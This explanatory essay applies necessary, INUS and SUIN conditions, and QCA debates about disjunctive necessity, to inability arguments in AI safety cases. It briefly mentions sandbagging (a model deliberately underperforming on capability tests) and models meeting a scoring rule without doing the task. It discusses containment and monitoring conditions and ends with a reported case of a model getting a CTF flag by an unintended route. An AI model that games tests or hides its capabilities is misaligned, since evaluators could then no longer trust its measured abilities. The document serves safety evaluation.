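# SUIN Conditions and Disjunctive Capability Requirements in AI Risk Claims

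## Necessary capabilities, deviant successes and SUIN conditions

An inability argument is an argument that an AI system is safe because it is too weak to do a particular kind of harm. It depends on identifying a capability that the harm requires, such as skill at finding software flaws or practical laboratory experience, and on evidence that the system lacks it. If a person or system completes the harmful task without that capability, the claim that the harm requires it is false. One repair is to claim instead that the harm requires X or Y or Z, rather than X alone. Social scientists who compare historical cases call each item on such a list a SUIN condition, and they have long disagreed about when the list is meaningful.

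### Necessary conditions and the inability argument

A necessary condition of an outcome is one that is present in every case of the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses the example of a locked front door. If I opened the door in the normal way, I used my key. By contraposition, if I did not use my key, I did not open the door in the normal way. A sufficient condition is one whose presence guarantees the outcome. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright pointed out that each notion can define the other. B is necessary for A exactly when the absence of B is sufficient for the absence of A.

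An inability argument takes exactly this step. Write H for "the system causes the harm" and C for "the system has the capability":

1. The necessity premise: the harm requires the capability (if H, then C).
2. The absence premise: the system lacks the capability (not C).
3. The conclusion: the system does not cause the harm (not H).

If both premises are true, the conclusion must be too, so any dispute must be about the premises. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, sets out an argument of the same form from Theda Skocpol's work on revolutions. Strong rural community solidarity requires that peasants hold significant land and have some autonomy. Peasants in Prussia east of the Elbe had neither to any real degree, so they lacked it. Mahoney notes that either premise could be mistaken, but that is separate from the argument's form.

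Mahoney also describes what political scientists call a hoop test. Failing the test rules out a hypothesis, but passing it does not confirm the hypothesis. In an inability argument, the hypothesis is that the system can cause the harm, and the test is whether it has the required capability. If it does, this argument for its safety no longer holds, but that does not show that the system is dangerous.

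*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) places inability among four types of safety argument. A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that deploying a system in a particular setting will probably not do serious damage. The paper illustrates the four types with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service says that it is secure (deference). An inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting, even if the developer published the system and removed every restriction on it.

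Their template for such an argument has six parts, which divide fairly neatly between the two premises. A red team (people who play the attacker) lists strategies by which users or the system itself could cause the harm. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies. For a terrorist who wants a bioweapon recipe from a chatbot, for example, the proxy is scoring above 50% on a set of related questions. For a system that tries to survive and earn money on the internet, it is setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The necessity premise depends on the choice of proxies and on the claim that the red team is about as good as real attackers at thinking up strategies. The absence premise depends on the remaining claims, which are that the system fails the tasks even after fine-tuning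 (further training aimed at those tasks), that fine-tuning reliably brings out what the system can do, and that the system will not gain the ability during deployment.

Clymer and colleagues concede that red teams will inevitably miss some routes to harm. A missed route may not require the capability that was tested, so that capability may not be necessary for harm. To compensate, they propose a margin of safety, meaning evidence that the system fails even much easier versions of the task.

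The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a reason why something is so from a reason for thinking that it is so. A seminar may be good because Solange, a lively and insightful speaker, is there. Or Solange may simply have a knack for picking good seminars, in which case her presence is evidence of the seminar's quality but doesn't contribute to it. Proxy tasks are often like the second case. Answering a question set isn't part of building a weapon, so a low score is at best evidence that the system lacks some other ability that the harm does depend on. A system that has that ability can fail the proxy and still be dangerous.

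Clymer and colleagues rate capability evaluations as practical and say they can give strong evidence, but rate them poorly on scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability and that later ones would need other arguments. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that most evaluations used tasks much easier than those a catastrophe would require. A system that fails the easier tasks is unlikely to manage the harder ones, but a pass removes that reassurance and is only weak evidence that the system could do them. Carnegie proposed adding "limit evals", such as having a model guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction.

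### What a deviant success does to the claim

A deviant success is a harmful task that a system, person or group completes without the capability that others had called necessary. Because the form of the inability argument is sound, a deviant success means that someone has made a mistake, which could be in any of several places. Suppose a householder insists that nobody gets into the house without the key, then one morning finds a stranger in the kitchen, apparently with no key. The householder could respond in six ways.

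1. The capability was there and the measurement missed it. The stranger had a copy of the key. With an AI system, the evaluators may have prompted it badly, or it may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. The absence premise was false and the necessity premise survives.
2. The task was not really completed. The stranger got no further than the porch. An AI system may likewise satisfy a scoring rule without doing the thing that the score stood for.
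3. The claim's scope narrows. The householder only meant getting in "without violence", a qualification that the encyclopedia's door example does in fact contain. Mahoney points out that generalisations of this sort hold only within scope conditions, which may be severe, and what matters is that the case at hand falls inside them.
4. The claim becomes probabilistic. People nearly always need the key. In Mahoney's terms the hoop test has turned into a "straw in the wind" test, one that counts for or against a hypothesis without settling it.
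5. The claim becomes a disjunction, a statement of the form "X or Y or Z". Getting in takes the key, or a lock pick, or a crowbar.
6. The householder drops the claim, and stops treating a missing key as any protection.

These responses are not equally easy to check. Someone who blames the measurement predicts that a better test will find the capability, and a denial of the success can be checked by looking more closely at what the system did. Adding a disjunct requires no new discovery, because the deviant success itself supplies the item to add. A disjunction extended after an event in order to cover it is a post hoc disjunction. It may still be true and informative, since a householder who learns that locks can be picked knows more about the house than before. But because adding a disjunct is so easy, there is reason to ask what the longer claim still rules out.

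### Mackie's house fire

Equifinality underlies all of these ideas. *QCA for field research* (2025), a text on a method for comparing cases by their combinations of conditions, defines it as the existence of several causal pathways to the same result. Philosophers came to the subject by asking what it means to call something a cause when other things could have produced the same effect.

*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) describes a house fire that experts attribute to an electrical short-circuit. Mackie proposed that the experts mean the short-circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions (short-circuit, inflammable material, no sprinkler) that was enough for the fire. They can't mean that it was sufficient by itself, because there would have been no fire without inflammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right spot. Nor can they mean that it was necessary,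 because they know that other sets of conditions, such as one involving an overturned oil stove, would also have been enough. The short-circuit was therefore an INUS condition, an Insufficient but Necessary part of a condition that was itself Unnecessary but Sufficient.

In symbols, let A be the short-circuit, B the rest of its package, and D all the other packages that would have produced a fire. Write ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", and ↔ for "if and only if":

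fire ↔ (A ∧ B) ∨ D

A is an INUS condition when a formula of this kind holds and neither A alone nor B alone is enough for the fire. For A to have caused this particular fire, A and B must also both have been present, and the packages in D that do not include A must have been absent, so the investigators also check that nobody knocked over a stove.

### SUIN conditions

Mahoney, Kimball and Koivu (2009), in *The Logic of Historical Explanation in the Social Sciences*, listed five types of cause that historical explanations normally use: necessary but not sufficient causes, sufficient but not necessary causes, causes that are both necessary and sufficient, Mackie's INUS conditions, and SUIN conditions. A SUIN condition is a Sufficient but Unnecessary part of a factor that is itself Insufficient but Necessary for the outcome.

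SUIN is nearly the reverse of Mackie's INUS, in structure as well as in name. An INUS condition belongs to a package whose members must all be present, whereas a SUIN condition is one of several ways of having a necessary factor, and any one of them is enough. The literature calls that factor a higher-order concept, though "unifying factor" is a plainer name.

Mackie's fire can illustrate both structures at once. Suppose, to keep things short, that only two things could have started it, a short-circuit (S) or an overturned stove (O), and that either would have needed inflammable material (M) and no working sprinkler (N). Then:

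fire ↔ (S ∨ O) ∧ M ∧ N

Multiplied out, the right-hand side becomes (S ∧ M ∧ N) ∨ (O ∧ M ∧ N), which is Mackie's formula, with the short-circuit as an INUS condition inside the first package. Left as it stands, it shows a factor, S ∨ O, that every fire needs. That factor has an ordinary name, a source of ignition. The short-circuit is sufficient for there being a source of ignition, and unnecessary, because the stove would also serve. The source of ignition is necessary for the fire and, without M and N, insufficient. So the same short-circuit is also a SUIN condition. All five types of cause appear in this one formula:

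| Type of cause | In the house fire |
|---|---|
| Necessary, not sufficient | Inflammable material (M) |
| Sufficient, not necessary | Short-circuit, material and no sprinkler together (S ∧ M ∧ N) |
| Necessary and sufficient | The whole formula, (S ∨ O) ∧ M ∧ N |
| INUS | The short-circuit, as part of the package S ∧ M ∧ N |
| SUIN | The short-circuit, as one way of having a source of ignition |

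The word "sufficient" in the acronym is the likeliest source of confusion. A short-circuit is sufficient for ignition and nowhere near sufficient for a house fire. Carried over to AI, with U for the unifying factor and → for "if … then":

H → U, and U ↔ (X ∨ Y ∨ Z)

These imply that H → (X ∨ Y ∨ Z), so the harm requires at least one of the three. They do not imply that X, or Y, or even all three together will produce the harm. A reader who takes "one of X, Y or Z is required" to mean "any of X, Y or Z is enough" has reversed the implication, and will wrongly conclude that any system that can do Y will cause a catastrophe.

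Anyone can join two unrelated things with "or" and declare the result necessary, so a unifying factor is always available by logic alone. "Source of ignition" is more informative because it describes what short-circuits and stoves have in common that matters to a fire. An investigator can use it to recognise a dropped cigarette as a third case before one has caused a house fire. The investigator could not do this with a list whose items share only the fact that each once led to the harm.

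### Denying a disjunction

The two structures differ sharply in what they ask of someone who wants to show that the harm will not happen. The rule is Augustus De Morgan's. Writing ¬ for "not":

¬(X ∧ Y ∧ Z) ↔ ¬X ∨ ¬Y ∨ ¬Z

¬(X ∨ Y ∨ Z) ↔ ¬X ∧ ¬Y ∧ ¬Z

If a harm requires X, Y and Z together, a developer can rule it out by showing that any one of them is absent, and can choose whichever is easiest to rule out. A house with nothing flammable in it will not burn, even if the wiring is faulty. If the harm requires at least one of X, Y and Z, the developer has to show that all three are absent. Showing that the wiring is safe does little on its own to rule out a fire if the stove could also start one. An inability argument then needs three absence premises instead of one, and each needs its own test and could be wrong.

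Even three successful tests leave a gap, which Mackie noted in a footnote about everyday speech. People say "either X or Y will do, but nothing else will" when they mean that the disjunction is necessary. Taken literally, this means only that no other condition is sufficient. The disjunction is necessary only if the event also cannot happen without a sufficient condition. Red teams similarly produce a list of routes that they believe would work, and that list is a necessary disjunction only if it is complete and the harm cannot happen without a route that guarantees it. The second assumption could be false for systems whose behaviour varies from run to run. A route that fails 99 times in 100 is not a sufficient condition, but somebody who tries it enough times may still succeed.

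### The same structure in AI research

A search, though not exhaustive, found no AI safety source that uses the term SUIN. Applying it to claims about AI capabilities should therefore be treated as an extension of the social-science idea, not as established vocabulary in the field. Social scientists still use the term. Mahoney and Barrenechea, in *The logic of counterfactual analysis in case-study explanation*, compare "what if it had been absent?" questions about necessary, sufficient, INUS and SUIN conditions, and judge the necessary and SUIN versions the most useful.

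Mechanistic Validity's *A10 — Regularity / INUS Conditions* extends Mackie's term to the insides of transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. An attention head, a small component of the network, counts as an INUS condition of some behaviour if its sub-circuit needs it to produce that behaviour and the model has other sub-circuits that produce the same behaviour. This use of the term concerns how a model produces a behaviour and doesn't address what a model would need to do harm.

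The SUIN structure also appears in safety writing, though not under that name. Clymer and colleagues give a short rationale for a security standard that Anthropic had adopted. A system is likely safe if it cannot replicate autonomously, or if its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are secure and its actions on the server are well monitored. If we set aside "likely", it follows by De Morgan's rule that the system is unsafe only if it can replicate and either its weights are insecure or its monitoring is poor. Insecure weights and poor monitoring are then SUIN conditions of danger. Either is enough for containment to fail, and that failure is necessary for danger but not enough for it, since on this rationale a system that cannot replicate is safe even if its weights are insecure and its monitoring is poor. Here the unifying factor has an obvious name, containment failure,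 and nobody added the two conditions to explain away an embarrassment.

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021), a paper on explaining the outputs of machine-learning models, quantifies disjunctive necessity. It measures how necessary a set of factors is for an output by the probability that at least one of them is present, given that the output has occurred. Suppose a model gives some output 100 times, one factor is present in 70 of those cases, and a second is present in 20 of the remaining 30. The first factor alone scores 0.7 and the pair scores 0.9. Adding a factor to the set never lowers the score, even if the factor is irrelevant, and a factor that is nearly always present pushes the score close to 1 by itself.

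## Interwar democracies and the measurement of trivial disjunctions

Adding an item to a disjunction can only help it pass a test of necessity, so researchers who test disjunctions need another check on whether the result is informative. Social scientists argued over what that check should be while studying why some interwar European democracies survived and others did not. In their data, the condition "economically developed or not urbanised" looked necessary for a democracy to survive, and almost exactly as necessary for one to break down.

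### Qualitative Comparative Analysis and the interwar data

Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA) is a method for comparing a modest number of cases, often ten to a hundred, by their combinations of conditions. The sociologist Charles Ragin introduced it in the late 1980s. A researcher chooses an outcome and a handful of conditions, then records which conditions each case meets. Cases with the same combination share a row of a "truth table", and Boolean algebra condenses the table into a shorter formula for the outcome.

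In the simplest version of QCA, a case either has a condition or lacks it. In fuzzy-set QCA, each case gets a score from 0 to 1 for how far it has the condition, and a score above 0.5 means the case is more in the set than out of it. "Not" means one minus the score, "and" means the lower of two scores, and "or" means the higher. Ragin (2024), in *QCA Research Notes*, illustrates "or" with creditworthiness, which a person can have through significant assets or a high income. Someone who scores 0.8 for assets and 0.1 for income scores 0.8 for creditworthiness.

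The interwar data cover 18 countries and bear on Seymour Martin Lipset's question of how much economic development a democracy needs. The outcome is survival (S), and the five conditions are development (D), urbanisation (U), high literacy (L), industrialisation (I) and political stability (G). *Standards of Good Practice and the Methodology of Necessary Conditions* (Thiem 2015) prints the truth table with the countries in each row, so readers can check most of the argument by hand.

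Democracy survived in Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Finland, France, Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It broke down in Austria, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Romania and Spain. Ten countries count as developed, namely the eight survivors plus Austria and Germany. Only five count as urbanised (Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom), and all five are developed.

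### Consistency, coverage and relevance

For yes/no data, any claim that a condition is necessary for an outcome sorts the cases into four groups. Let a be the number of cases with both the condition and the outcome, b the number with the outcome only, c the number with the condition only, and d the number with neither. Then:

Consistency = a / (a + b)

Coverage = a / (a + c)

Relevance of necessity (RoN) = (b + d) / (b + c + d)

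Consistency is the share of cases with the outcome that also have the condition. The b cases are deviant because they have the outcome without the condition, and a perfectly necessary condition has none. By convention, researchers want a consistency of at least 0.9. Coverage is the share of cases with the condition that also have the outcome, so it falls when the condition is much more common than the outcome. RoN is the share of cases that lack the condition, after excluding those with both the condition and the outcome, so it is close to zero when almost every case has the condition.

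Development does well on all three measures. All eight countries where democracy survived were developed, democracy collapsed in two developed countries, and the other eight countries were neither developed nor survivors, so a = 8, b = 0, c = 2 and d = 8. Consistency is 1, and coverage and RoN are both 0.8. Literacy also has a consistency of 1, since all eight survivors had it, but so did five of the countries where democracy collapsed, which lowers coverage to 0.62 and RoN to 0.5. The tutorial *Necessary and sufficient conditions in QCA using R* finds the same contrast in the graded scores, where literacy is less relevant than development because so many countries score near one on it.

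With graded scores, write X for a country's score on the condition and Y for its score on the outcome, and add up over all countries:

Consistency = Σ min(X, Y) / Σ Y

Coverage = Σ min(X, Y) / Σ X

RoN = Σ (1 − X) / Σ (1 − min(X, Y))

If every score is 0 or 1, these reduce to the yes/no formulas.

Coverage and RoN can differ sharply when the outcome is common. Suppose 90 cases out of 100 have the outcome and all 100 have the condition. Coverage is 0.9 and RoN is 0. The coverage score is high even though the condition cannot be used to distinguish one case from another. A condition present in every case always has coverage equal to the frequency of the outcome, so a coverage score is hard to interpret without knowing that frequency.

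### One condition for two opposite outcomes

On the graded scores, "D or not U" has a consistency of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.51 as a necessary condition for survival. Schneider, in *Realists and Idealists in QCA*, tested the same expression against breakdown and got 0.95 and 0.55. By consistency alone, being developed or not urbanised would therefore count as necessary for both the survival and the collapse of a democracy.

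In the yes/no version, a country lacks "D or not U" only if it is undeveloped and urbanised, and there was no such country in interwar Europe. All 18 countries therefore satisfy the condition, including the eight where democracy survived and the ten where it broke down. Consistency is 1 for both outcomes. Coverage is 0.44 for survival and 0.56 for breakdown, which are the shares of countries with each outcome. RoN is 0 for both. The claim that "D or not U" is necessary for survival means that no undeveloped, urbanised country kept its democracy, and the data contain no country that could have tested this.

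In yes/no data, a condition can pass the necessity test for both an outcome and its opposite only if nearly all cases have it. The share of all cases that have the condition is a weighted average of the two consistency scores, so if both scores are at least 0.95, at least 95% of cases have the condition.

Graded data allow a second way for a condition to have high consistency for both outcomes. If every country scored 0.5 on the condition and 0.5 on survival, it would also score 0.5 on breakdown, and the condition would have a consistency of 1 for both outcomes. RoN would also equal 1, so it would not detect the problem. The total score on the condition helps show which of the two explanations applies here. Consistency divided by coverage equals that total divided by the total score on the outcome. The ratio is about 1.9 for survival and 1.7 for breakdown, and the survival and breakdown totals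 must add up to 18. Solving gives a survival total of about 8.5 and a total for "D or not U" of a little over 16 out of 18. The average country therefore scores about 0.9 on the condition, so the condition is close to universal in the graded data too, and RoN is just under 0.2 for either outcome.

### What "or" does to the scores

Thiem's working paper explains the rising consistency by a general rule that logicians call monotonicity. If P is necessary for Q, then "P or anything else" is also necessary for Q, because any case that has P also has "P or anything else". The same holds for graded scores, because "P or anything else" takes the higher of the two scores, which is never below the score for P.

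Adding a disjunct can lower RoN but never raise it, whereas consistency can rise but never fall. The added disjunct raises the total score on the condition by some amount and the overlap with the outcome by no more than that, so the numerator of the RoN formula shrinks by at least as much as the denominator. Because the numerator is never larger than the denominator, the fraction cannot rise. In the graded interwar data, development alone has a consistency of 0.83 and a RoN of 0.81. Adding "or not U" raises consistency to 0.96 and lowers RoN to under 0.2.

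Ragin observes that joining conditions with "or" tends to give most cases high scores, especially when the conditions overlap little. If conditions are independent and each holds in half of all cases, a disjunction of two holds in 75% of cases, one of three in 88%, and one of four in 94%. Fewer conditions are needed to cover most cases when each added condition picks up the cases the others miss. In the interwar data, all eight undeveloped countries were non-urban, so "not U" covered every country that D had missed.

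The number of candidate expressions also matters. Each of five conditions can appear in a disjunction as itself, as its negation, or not at all, which gives 242 possible expressions, counting single conditions. The 32 longest each rule out just one combination of the five conditions. The 18 countries occupy only nine of the 32 combinations, so 23 of the longest disjunctions are true of every country in the study. A computer search for expressions with high consistency is therefore bound to find some.

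### The dispute between Thiem and Schneider

The argument began with the practical question of what QCA researchers may assume about combinations that never occurred. The 23 empty rows of the interwar truth table are known as logical remainders. Researchers can often get a much shorter formula by assuming that some of these hypothetical countries would have kept their democracies. Schneider and Claudius Wagemann proposed a procedure, Enhanced Standard Analysis, that uses necessity claims to restrict such assumptions. A researcher who has concluded that literacy is necessary for survival may not assume that a country with low literacy would have survived. An inability argument relies on the same inference, from "necessary" to "so it would not have happened without it".

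Thiem objected that researchers had, for no logical reason, looked for necessary conditions almost exclusively among single conditions. He exhaustively searched the interwar data at a cut-off of 0.9 and found eight minimal expressions, seven of them disjunctions. The table gives his consistency and coverage scores. The country counts come from his truth table, and RoN follows from those two scores and the survival total of about 8.5.

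| Condition | Countries that have it (of 18) | Consistency | Coverage | RoN (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L and G | 9 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.8 |
| D or U or I | 10 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.7 |
| D or not G | 15 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.4 |
| D or not L or I | 15 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.4 |
| D or U or not L | 15 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.4 |
| D or not I | 18 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.2 |
| D or not U | 18 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.2 |
| I or not U | 18 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.2 |

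If a researcher treats all eight as necessary, each of the 23 empty rows contradicts at least one of them. No assumptions remain available, so the formula for survival only lists two rows from the table, one containing Finland and Ireland and the other Belgium, Czechoslovakia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Thiem then reanalysed 36 outcomes from 21 published studies. The studies had reported at most four necessary conditions for any outcome, but his searches, using the studies' own cut-offs, found between 2 and 253. In 29 of the 32 outcomes where the test was possible, the procedure blocked every assumption that QCA would otherwise have used.

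He argued that the definition of "P is necessary for Q" places no restriction on the form of P. The parts of P need not have anything in common, and P need not be a cause of Q. By this definition, wet streets are necessary for rain, and being poisoned is necessary for being bitten by a rattlesnake. Necessity, he wrote, depends on the data and on "the algebraic laws that define the operation of necessity", not on whether researchers interpret something causally. He accused Schneider and Wagemann of contradicting themselves by writing in their textbook that one disjunction passed the criterion for a necessary condition and then advising readers not to interpret it as one.

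Schneider replied to a later version of the paper, published in 2017. He argued that a necessity claim must meet three standards and that Thiem had applied only the first. First, the condition must be consistent. Second, it must be relevant, which rules out the six expressions in the table with RoN below 0.5. Third, its disjuncts must be ways of having some factor that the researcher can name, as the definition of a SUIN condition implies.

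Schneider complained that Thiem had lowered the consistency cut-off to 0.75 for the 21 studies, which makes it easier for any given expression to pass. However, Thiem's count of expressions rose for 23 outcomes and fell for ten. The count can fall because a lower cut-off lets shorter expressions through, and each of these replaces the longer ones built on it.

A separate complaint seems to matter more for Thiem's result. The software returns a list of alternative expressions, each of which passes on its own, and Schneider says that Thiem in effect joined them all with "and". The joint expression is then usually no longer necessary for the outcome. In one of the reanalysed data sets, on Swiss policy-making, the eight disjunctions joined this way describe nothing. Ragin explains in his notes why this happens with imperfect claims. If two conditions each have a consistency of 0.9 and their exceptions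 are different cases, joining them with "and" gives a consistency of only 0.8.

Of the seven disjunctions in the table, only "D or U or I" passes the RoN test. Schneider suggested, as an illustration, that it might stand for "modernised society". Development, urbanisation and industry would then be three attributes that define modernity rather than cause it. When he ran the enhanced procedure with this one necessity claim, the procedure gave the shortest available formula, so the collapse Thiem had described did not occur.

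Every urbanised or industrialised country in the table is also developed, so in yes/no terms "D or U or I" picks out the same ten countries as D alone. Adding U and I makes a difference only in the graded scores, where it raises consistency from 0.83 to 0.90, just enough to meet the convention. This could be evidence that modernity is a better concept than development, or it could be a claim that failed and then passed after two additions. The scores fit both readings. Having a name for the disjunction doesn't help to choose between them, because Schneider says that researchers usually don't know the unifying factor before the analysis and have to conceptualise it once they have found the disjunction, and a resourceful researcher can probably find a name for most lists of three.

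Thiem is right about the logic, and Schneider's reply does not refute him. "D or not U" satisfies the definition of a necessary condition for survival, or very nearly does. Schneider's standards concern which of the many true necessity claims researchers should rely on. Ragin's vocabulary distinguishes meeting the definition from being worth relying on. He suggests reporting only that cases with the outcome consistently share some earlier condition, and reserving the word "necessary" for conditions that also make sense as requirements and matter to the theory. Nearly every heroin user once drank milk, but milk does not make sense as a gateway to heroin. Air is necessary for a social revolution, but no theory of revolution needs to mention it.

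### The minimal-disjunction view

Schneider calls researchers like himself QCA realists and contrasts them with idealists, chief among them the philosopher Michael Baumgartner, who reject separate tests of necessity. Baumgartner (2014) argues in *Parsimony and Causality* that Boolean methods look for causes in the sense of difference-makers. A factor that can be dropped without loss makes no difference, so the proper target is a formula with no redundant parts, namely a minimally necessary disjunction of minimally sufficient combinations. Each combination guarantees the outcome only with all its parts, and the disjunction covers every case of the outcome only with all its combinations. Mackie's formula for the house fire has this form.

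This deals with padding without appealing to concepts. Monotonicity permits endless additions to a necessary condition, and minimality removes them. In the yes/no interwar data, D is necessary by itself, so "or not U" is redundant. The sufficiency requirement is just as important. With graded scores, D falls short of 0.9 and "D or not U" counts as minimal at that cut-off, which is why it is on Thiem's list. It still fails Baumgartner's standard, because neither D nor "not U" guarantees survival. Germany and Austria were developed and lost their democracies, and nine of the 13 non-urban countries lost theirs. Thiem has some sympathy with this view, remarking in a footnote that preliminary tests for necessity may serve no purpose because necessary conditions need not be difference-makers.

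Schneider concedes that the position is formally correct within its own theory of causation, but objects that real data seldom yield such a formula. He took the 21 data sets from Thiem's reanalysis and derived the shortest formula for each outcome and for its opposite, at cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.75, for a total of 84 analyses. For each, he checked whether the whole disjunction was consistent enough to be necessary, whether each combination in it was consistent enough to be sufficient, and whether the data supported only one formula. Seventeen of the 84 (20%) met all three conditions. For the interwar data, the shortest formula is "developed and not industrialised, or urbanised and stable". It accounts for six of the eight surviving democracies, missing France and Sweden, and its graded consistency as a necessary condition is 0.71.

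An idealist could answer that the other 67 analyses do not support a causal conclusion, and that saying so is better than relaxing the standard. The 20% figure measures how often published data meet that standard. It does not show that the standard is mistaken, but it does mean that someone who must decide on the available evidence will usually lack a formula that meets it.

### Studying a deviant case before changing the claim

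None of these measures helps researchers decide what to do with a deviant case. Schneider and Rohlfing (2013), in *Combining QCA and Process Tracing in Set-Theoretic Multi-Method Research*, recommend process tracing before revising the claim. This means following the sequence of events within the case to see whether the supposed cause did what the theory says it did.

Schneider and Rohlfing's example uses data on 61 governments in 11 Latin American countries. Of these governments, 37 liberalised trade gradually. Economic growth was present in 32 of the 37, a consistency of 0.86, which is too low for growth to count as a necessary condition. Growth and normal inflation could both be signs of a "conducive economic environment", so Schneider and Rohlfing joined them with "or". At least one of the two was present in 34 of the 37 cases, which raised consistency to 0.92, with a coverage of 0.65.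 The three deviant cases were two Bolivian governments of the 1980s and the Venezuelan government of 1994 to 1999, all of which liberalised gradually with neither growth nor normal inflation.

They distinguish three sources of deviance, and only one of them calls for a longer list. The case may not belong to the population that the claim is about. The researcher may have set the threshold for a condition or for the outcome in the wrong place, so that a small and justified correction turns the deviant case into an ordinary one. Or the claim may really have left out a condition. In that last situation a candidate for addition has to meet three requirements:

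1. The deviant case has the new condition.
2. The new condition is functionally equivalent to all the existing disjuncts, meaning that it is another way of having the same factor.
3. The outcome would not have occurred in the absence of the new condition.

To test equivalence, they advise comparing the deviant case with one ordinary case for each existing disjunct, each with only that disjunct. Such cases can be scarce. Of the 34 ordinary cases, three had growth alone and two had normal inflation alone. For graded data, *Improving research on necessary conditions* (Rohlfing and Schneider 2013) gives formulas for finding the most typical and most deviant cases. The most deviant case has the outcome to a high degree and the condition hardly at all. The R package *SetMethods* automates the choice.

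Schneider and Rohlfing then imagine that research on one of the three deviant cases points to an unstable exchange rate. To add "unstable exchange rate" to the list, a researcher would need evidence that politicians in Venezuela, for example, saw an unstable currency as favourable to gradual liberalisation. All three deviant cases had an unstable exchange rate, so adding it raises consistency to 1. Coverage falls only slightly, to 0.61, and they describe the new expression as fully consistent and non-trivial.

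But 37 of the 61 governments liberalised gradually, so any condition that every case has would also have a coverage of 0.61. One of the two people who had proposed RoN the year before co-wrote the paper, yet the repaired disjunction is true of all 61 governments. Its RoN is therefore 0, down from 0.33 before the repair, and it is now perfectly consistent with the absence of gradual liberalisation too. This makes it trivial in the same way as "D or not U".

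The repair also removes useful evidence. Schneider and Rohlfing had recommended comparing Peru in 1980–85, which had growth and liberalised gradually, with Peru in 1990–95, which had no growth and did not liberalise gradually. The two cases matched on every other condition in the table, so comparing them is about as close as such data come to an experiment on whether growth matters. But Peru in 1990–95 had an unstable exchange rate, so the longer list counts it as having a conducive economic environment, even though it had neither growth nor normal inflation. No government then lacks the supposedly necessary factor, so comparisons of this kind are no longer possible.

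The exchange-rate finding was hypothetical, and the advice to study the case first is sound. But a researcher could follow that advice, find real evidence that the new item worked in the deviant case, and still end up with a list that excludes no cases. Process tracing shows whether an item belongs on the list for that case. To check whether the list still distinguishes between cases, the researcher has to recalculate RoN across all of them after each addition.

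### Searching for disjunctions, or refusing them

Searching for disjunctions before any particular case needs explaining is another way to avoid adding an item each time a case contradicts the claim. Bol and Luppi proposed a procedure for this in 2013, called systematic necessity assessment. Vis and Dul (2016), in *Analyzing Relationships of Necessity Not Just in Kind But Also in Degree*, describe it as a way of identifying combinations in which one condition or another is necessary, and approve of it because it considers several conditions at once. They consider it good practice to look for single necessary conditions first and to turn to disjunctions only when there are none.

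A systematic search treats every candidate alike, whereas a researcher repairing a claim looks only for something the deviant case happens to have. But the search doesn't prevent trivial results, as Thiem's 253 results for one outcome suggest, so someone still has to sort what it finds. Vis and Dul sort disjunctions into three kinds, which they illustrate with the ingredients of an apple pie. The first kind contains redundant items and should be avoided. In the second, the items are direct equivalents, such as red apples and green apples, which are both apples. In the third, the items are only indirect equivalents, such as a green apple and pentyl pentanoate, a chemical that smells of apple. Either can give a pie its apple sensation, but they are not both apples, so the factor that unites them has to be the sensation. Finding the right factor may therefore mean describing more carefully what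 the outcome depends on.

Vis and Dul nevertheless think single necessary conditions are more meaningful, and Jan Dul's method, Necessary Condition Analysis, does not look for disjunctions. Dul (2026), in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, defines a necessary condition as one whose absence nothing else can make up for. For example, an applicant without a high school diploma will not get into university, however motivated. The method tolerates some exceptions, but by this definition a factor with a working substitute was never necessary, and the researcher should say so rather than add the substitute to the claim as an alternative. Dul considers it useful to find that a factor is not necessary, because this shows that people can manage without something they had thought essential.

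## A hacking exercise solved without the intended exploit

Developers have often argued that an AI model adds little cyber risk because it is poor at finding and exploiting software flaws. This assumes that serious cyber harm requires that skill. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that a model had obtained the answer to a hacking exercise without using the flaw the exercise was about. The episode did no damage, but OpenAI described it in enough detail that it can serve as a real case for testing several responses to a deviant success.

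### From risk models to an inability claim

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could make the argument properly. Some of them worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the others at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). They begin with the conclusion, that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and break it down into claims that tests can support:

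1. Risk models. The developer lists ways the system could contribute to harm, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the system helps a technical non-expert to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
2. Proxy tasks. The developer chooses these for each risk model. Here they are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which a player has to recover a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. The pass marks come from how well people at each skill level do.
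3. Evaluation. The developer measures the system's scores, and argues that the testers drew out its full ability and that it was not deliberately underperforming.

If the system stays below the pass marks, the developer concludes that it cannot do the tasks, that it therefore cannot raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice, and that this risk model is of no concern. Once the developer has dealt with the other risk models in the same way, the conclusion follows for known kinds of attack.

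The argument relies on the necessity premise at several points. A low score on the proxy tasks is reassuring only if an attack requires the skills they test. Goemans and colleagues therefore ask for evidence that the tasks resemble the necessary steps of an attack, or that they predict success at tasks essential to it. They call the tasks adequate if failing to reach the pass mark "in either task suite" means that the risk model is not a concern. This treats finding and exploiting as jointly required within a risk model. The risk models themselves are alternatives, so the developer has to rule out every one.

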